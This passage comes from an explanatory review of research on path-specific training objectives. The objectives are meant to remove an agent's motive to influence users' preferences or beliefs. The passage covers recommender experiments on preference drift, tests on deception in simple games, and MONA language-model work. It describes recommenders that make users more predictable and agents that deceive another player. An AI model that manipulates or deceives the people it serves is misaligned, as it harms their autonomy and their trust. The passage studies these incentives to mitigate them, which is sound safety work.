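These results show that the replacement removes the motive to push, and that an agent trained this way can still respond to a change in Z. In this version of the game, nobody falls into the river without being pushed, so the person always stays where they are when the agent takes the long way. The constant and the natural value are therefore the same, and the results do not compare them.

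### Results with a content recommender

Farquhar and colleagues do compare them in the second environment, which they borrowed from earlier work by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users' preferences are represented by the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. Users also become more interested in whatever the system shows them, whether or not they click.

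The recommenders are small neural networks that each learn from clicks. Every 10 steps in a 2,000-step run, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones. This selection creates an incentive to make users more predictable, because a network that has done so gets more clicks and is more likely to be copied.

Farquhar and colleagues designated the users' preferences but not their loyalty, on the grounds that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They then calculated the score used for selection in three ways:

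- **Fixed state:** the users keep the preferences they had at the start.
- **State baseline:** each user type's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more popular with it at every step.
- **Policy baseline:** the users have the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been completely random.

Across 100 random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or appreciably changed the drift in loyalty. Calculating the replacement added less than 15 per cent to training time.

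The fixed state gives a controlled value and the policy baseline gives a natural one, so this is some evidence that the choice matters little in practice. But the two values would probably differ little in this environment anyway. Preferences change slowly, and random recommendations do not push a user consistently towards any one topic, so the baseline preferences probably stay close to the original ones. The environment also has nothing like the hidden coin, which would make a user's baseline preferences informative about how well a particular recommendation works.

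Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed, which moves the recommenders to different environments during training so that they don't benefit from the users they have changed. At first, users' preferences drifted less. But the moves also had a regularising effect, which eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the more accurate recommenders caused more drift.

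### Drift without a motive

None of the methods stopped users' preferences from drifting. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one, even when changing preferences doesn't increase its reward, because it shows each user the same topics more often.

Preferences in this environment are therefore not stable in the sense that Farquhar and colleagues require, because actions not aimed at changing them still change them. The damage could be much greater if the content that most interests a user also radicalises them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's views would still show it, because it suits their current views.

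This kind of drift does not require a special training objective. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that many recommendation algorithms assume that preferences never change. Matrix factorisation, a common type, represents every user's rating of every item in a single table that does not vary over time. Like an agent trained with Z fixed at a constant, such an algorithm does not plan to change its users, but its recommendations still change them as a side effect.

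Replacing Z with its natural value does not prevent this either, because the agent then has no reason to limit the drift it adds beyond what would happen under the baseline.

### Later tests

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applied the method to deception in two simple games. The designated variable is what another player believes or does, and the objective removes the reward an agent would get by influencing that variable. Sahbane compared the method with shielding, which adds a safeguard against actions that would deceive the other player.

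An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing from changing a person's mind, whether honestly or deceptively, so it will not set out to teach, persuade or coordinate. A shield can allow these actions, but it needs a definition of deception that it can check. The difficulty with the path-specific objective is choosing Z. If Z is what the person believes, it covers both true and false beliefs, and setting it to a constant or to its natural value does not separate them.

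The closest later test at a larger scale is the set of language model experiments with MONA, whose objective leaves out later states entirely. The results therefore support removing an agent's motive to influence the future, but they don't show which value should replace Z.
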